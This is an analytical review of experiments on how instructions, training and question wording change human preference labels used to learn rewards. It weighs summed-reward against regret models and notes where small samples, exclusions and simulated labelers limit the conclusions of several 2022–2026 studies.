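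In the table, accuracy is the share of answers that match those of an error-free labeler who uses the target score. Subjects could also answer "same", so 50% is not the chance level. The loss column shows whether the target model fit the steered group significantly better than the control group. The last column shows whether rewards learned from the steered group's answers produced near-optimal behaviour more often.

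| Steering | Target score | Subjects, steered / control | Accuracy, control → steered | Better fit by loss? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Sum | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Sum | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Sum | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes | Yes |
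| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Yes |
| Question | Sum | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No | Mixed |

Every attempt to steer people toward the sum changed their answers, even when the only change was one sentence. Steering them toward regret worked with the display and with training in the same game, but failed in the new game and when only the question changed.

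Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people before they reached the second game. In a survey, the regret group reported more difficulty focusing than the summed-reward group and less confidence in calculating its score. The researchers also argue that the regret model already fit untrained subjects well, which left little room for improvement. However, the regret model got 73% of the control group's answers right, while training toward the sum reached 86% in the same game, which weakens that argument.

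### How much weight the numbers can bear

The display experiment produced the largest effect in the delivery game, but its groups judged different mixes of clips. A second round of labeling used pairs in which the game ends early in one clip, and it supplied 46% of the pairs for the summed-reward group and 41% for the regret group, but only 21% for the control group. An ending changes the score by 50 dollars, so these pairs may be easier to predict, which would explain part of the gain if the accuracies cover both rounds. The control group may also be largely the same data as the 2022 sample, since both have 50 people over two rounds and exactly 375 answers in the second.

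In the later experiments every group judged the same pairs, but the groups were very small. The significance tests treat each answer as a separate observation, although one person gave up to 50 answers. If two of the nine people who read the question about immediate outcomes had always chosen the option with the higher summed reward, and the other seven had answered like the control group, accuracy would have risen from 55% to 65%, which matches the observed gain. The wording may therefore have changed everyone's answers slightly, or changed only two people's answers by a lot.

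Exclusions could also have made the groups less alike. As in 2022, the researchers used a rules test and a sheep-collision check to decide whom to exclude. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the summed-reward group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the question experiment, it removed 33 of 60 people overall. A data management error destroyed the excluded answers from the display experiment, so nobody can check how including them would have changed the results.

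The training seems to have done more than teach people the reward better, since that alone should have made one group fit both models best, and none did. Some of the improvement may still reflect more careful answering, because the question about decision-making also slightly improved the summed-reward model's fit compared with the neutral question.

### What people did without steering

In the three control groups that labeled clips without tunnels after the display experiment, regret predicted 69%, 73% and 70% of the answers, compared with 54%, 60% and 55% for the sum. Regret predicted better even though these people had seen the van's running score during their lessons, which might have encouraged them to judge clips by it.

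These results make the 2022 finding more credible. In the display experiment, which followed the 2022 procedure, subjects answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and that wording might have led them to judge the van's decisions. The later control groups read a more neutral question and compared clips of random moves rather than pairs chosen to distinguish the two models. The subjects also came from a different recruitment site, and one group judged a different game. Still, the three groups contain only 29 people, and some of the researchers also worked on the 2022 study.

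The starting cell is shared, so the start value cancels, and the new data from these groups can't show whether people still subtract only about half of that value, as the 2022 subjects did.

Subjects who had learned a scoring rule also rated, from 1 to 7, how often they agreed with it. The summed-reward rule averaged 4.2 in the delivery game and 4.8 in the new game, while the regret rule averaged 6.3 and 6.6. So even people who could follow the summed-reward rule often thought it picked the wrong clip. These averages are rough because each group had ten people, but they are consistent with what the control groups did.

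The tunnels made it possible to test whether people judge a gamble by the decision or by its outcome, which the 2022 game could not do. The two scores fit the control group's answers about equally well, at 65.9% for regret and 67.8% for the change in expected return. The question meant to direct attention to outcomes significantly improved the fit of regret instead. Changing people's answers is evidently easier than designing a question that leads them to one particular score.

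### Better fit and better rewards did not always go together

Training people to add up rewards raised the summed-reward model's accuracy from 54% to 76%, but the rewards it learned from their answers produced worse driving than the rewards it learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse driving to the constant that comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal. The random clips lacked some of the pairs with early endings that had fixed this problem in 2022. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, with answers from a program that chose by summed reward, the learned rewards improved for all three groups. The researchers conclude that every kind of training improved the learned rewards, but the result for the summed-reward group contradicts this.

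In two cases, steering people toward regret had the opposite result. After training in the first game, and again when only the question changed, the steered subjects' choices fit the regret model no better than the control group's, but the rewards learned from their choices produced near-optimal behaviour more often. This could be a real benefit that the fit didn't capture, perhaps because people answered the most informative pairs more carefully, or it could be chance. The researchers judged these differences by eye from curves, and the many training sets behind each curve came from the same nine or ten people.

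### What this says about the 2017 instructions

Asking people about immediate outcomes, much as the 2017 instructions did, brought their answers closer to what summed reward predicts. This makes an old suspicion about the 2017 study a reasonable inference. If the 2017 contractors did choose largely by summed reward, their instructions may have been part of the reason, and people without those instructions might choose differently.

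Nobody has tested the 2017 wording itself, which limits the inference. The researchers considered a similar question, "Which path looks better, considering only exactly what happened during the path?", but voted to use the one about immediate outcomes instead.

Changing the question also left much of people's ordinary judgement in place. In all three groups of the question experiment, people were still more likely to choose a clip the more it improved the van's prospects. This influence was much weaker among people trained to judge clips by their summed reward. The 2017 contractors had more guidance than a single question but no lessons in adding up a score, so their answers might fall somewhere between those of people who were only asked a question and those of people who were trained. That would fit the report that they rewarded progress toward passing cars in Enduro, but it is a guess,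 because nobody tested them in this way.

It is even harder to say how large the effect would be for Atari or robot clips. In the delivery game, people knew what every square was worth and could add up three moves, but a contractor who watched a robot for 1.5 seconds had no known values to add up. Instructions might have less effect on such clips because people can't do the calculation the instructions suggest. They might also have more, because someone who doesn't know what a good gait looks like will rely on whatever the instructions mention. On a steady running task, where the two scores mostly agree, even a large change in how people judge could leave their answers almost unchanged.

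Training toward regret would be especially hard to transfer to Atari games or simulated robots, because the lessons depended on exact state values, which nobody has for those tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, but leave both that and tests with robots to later work. Still, if one sentence can change how people compare three-move paths on a grid when they know the rewards, researchers can't assume that the wording is harmless in tasks where the right answer is less clear.

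The same sensitivity could be useful. People who judge a gamble by its outcome provide different information about the reward than people who judge it by the decision, so the researchers propose collecting several sets of answers under different instructions and learning from all of them.

### When volunteers overruled the displayed score

A smaller study shows that people don't automatically follow a number on the screen. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start with a rough reward, such as a programmer's best guess, and learn a correction from comparisons. They fit the total of the two with the standard summed-reward formula. Most of their experiments used a scripted labeler with access to the true reward, but in one, five volunteers taught a simulated robot arm to open a window.

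After a practice round, the volunteers watched pairs of clips side by side, with each clip's cumulative reward shown above it. The researchers asked them to avoid ties and to use the reward only as a reference for difficult pairs. Each training run used 400 answers, collected 20 at a time. With this little feedback, the new method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, the 2021 method it builds on.

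Cao and colleagues illustrate one comparison and report that in cases like it, most labelers (which would be three or four of the five) preferred the clip with the lower cumulative reward. Their explanation is that a high-scoring clip can still look clumsy or indirect. They don't say how many such cases there were or how often the volunteers chose the clip with the higher reward in other comparisons.

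Displaying the sum seems to have made people follow it in the delivery experiment, but that experiment differed in two ways. The delivery subjects had learned that the score was the van's goal, whereas the volunteers had been told it was a tiebreaker. The scores also measured different things. In the window task, the reward for each step depends on how close the hand is to the handle and how far the window has opened, up to a maximum of 10. An arm that rests on the handle of an open window for a whole 50-step clip would score 500. An arm that opens the window during the clip would score less, because its early steps earn less, but many people would presumably rather see the window being opened.

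The volunteers' choices are evidence that people don't simply add up this benchmark's reward. Like the earlier Atari labels, these choices can't show whether people were adding up a reward of their own or judging the arm's decisions. The researchers measured the trained arm's success rate, but not how well any formula predicted the volunteers' answers. They attributed the mismatch to a difference between the benchmark's reward and human judgement, then used the old formula to fit a new reward, much as the Atari team had done in 2018.

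### Where labels come from in recent papers

Other recent work replaces the summed-reward model without adding new human evidence. *PAWS* uses advantages because earlier research suggested that they describe human preferences better, but its labels come from an oracle with access to the true rewards or to action values.

Simulated labels can also make a learned reward look well tested. Cao and colleagues report that one of their reward models agreed with the true reward on nearly 100% of comparisons within 50,000 training steps, but a program that adds up rewards had labeled those comparisons.

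*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses descriptions of outcomes instead of clips. A language model first proposes features that might matter, such as hospital capacity and lockdown strictness in a pandemic. The system then makes up pairs of outcomes, each described by its feature totals, and a labeler chooses the better one. In the experiments, the labeler was either a program with the true reward or another language model. The summed-reward formula suits this task better than it suits video clips, because the labeler sees totals and has no final scene from which to guess what happens next. For the language model's labels, the researchers kept the sum but replaced the logistic rule with the assumption that choices were error-free.

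These papers show that researchers were still using simulated labelers in 2025 and 2026, with both the summed-reward model and its main rival. Because they are individual examples, they can't show what share of current research uses human labels or reports held-out fit.

### Public data for new tests

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have released their subjects' choices, along with the interfaces and code, adding to the public data from 2022. Researchers can now test a new score without first recruiting labelers. Because the subjects had learned the reward, researchers can calculate each clip's summed reward and regret and compare any other score with both.

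| Data | Answers per group | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display experiment | About 1,800 to 2,500 | Tests of how people treat different starting positions | Groups judged different mixes of pairs |
| Training experiment | 473 to 497 | Comparison of trained and untrained people on the same pairs | Ten people per group; both clips start in the same place |
| Question experiment | 434 to 442 | Comparison of three questions on the same pairs | Nine people per group; both clips start in the same place |

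A next step would be to fit the 2022 mixed model to each group in the question experiment. If the weight on the end value were much lower for people who read the question about immediate outcomes, the difference would directly estimate how far one sentence can make labelers disregard the future.
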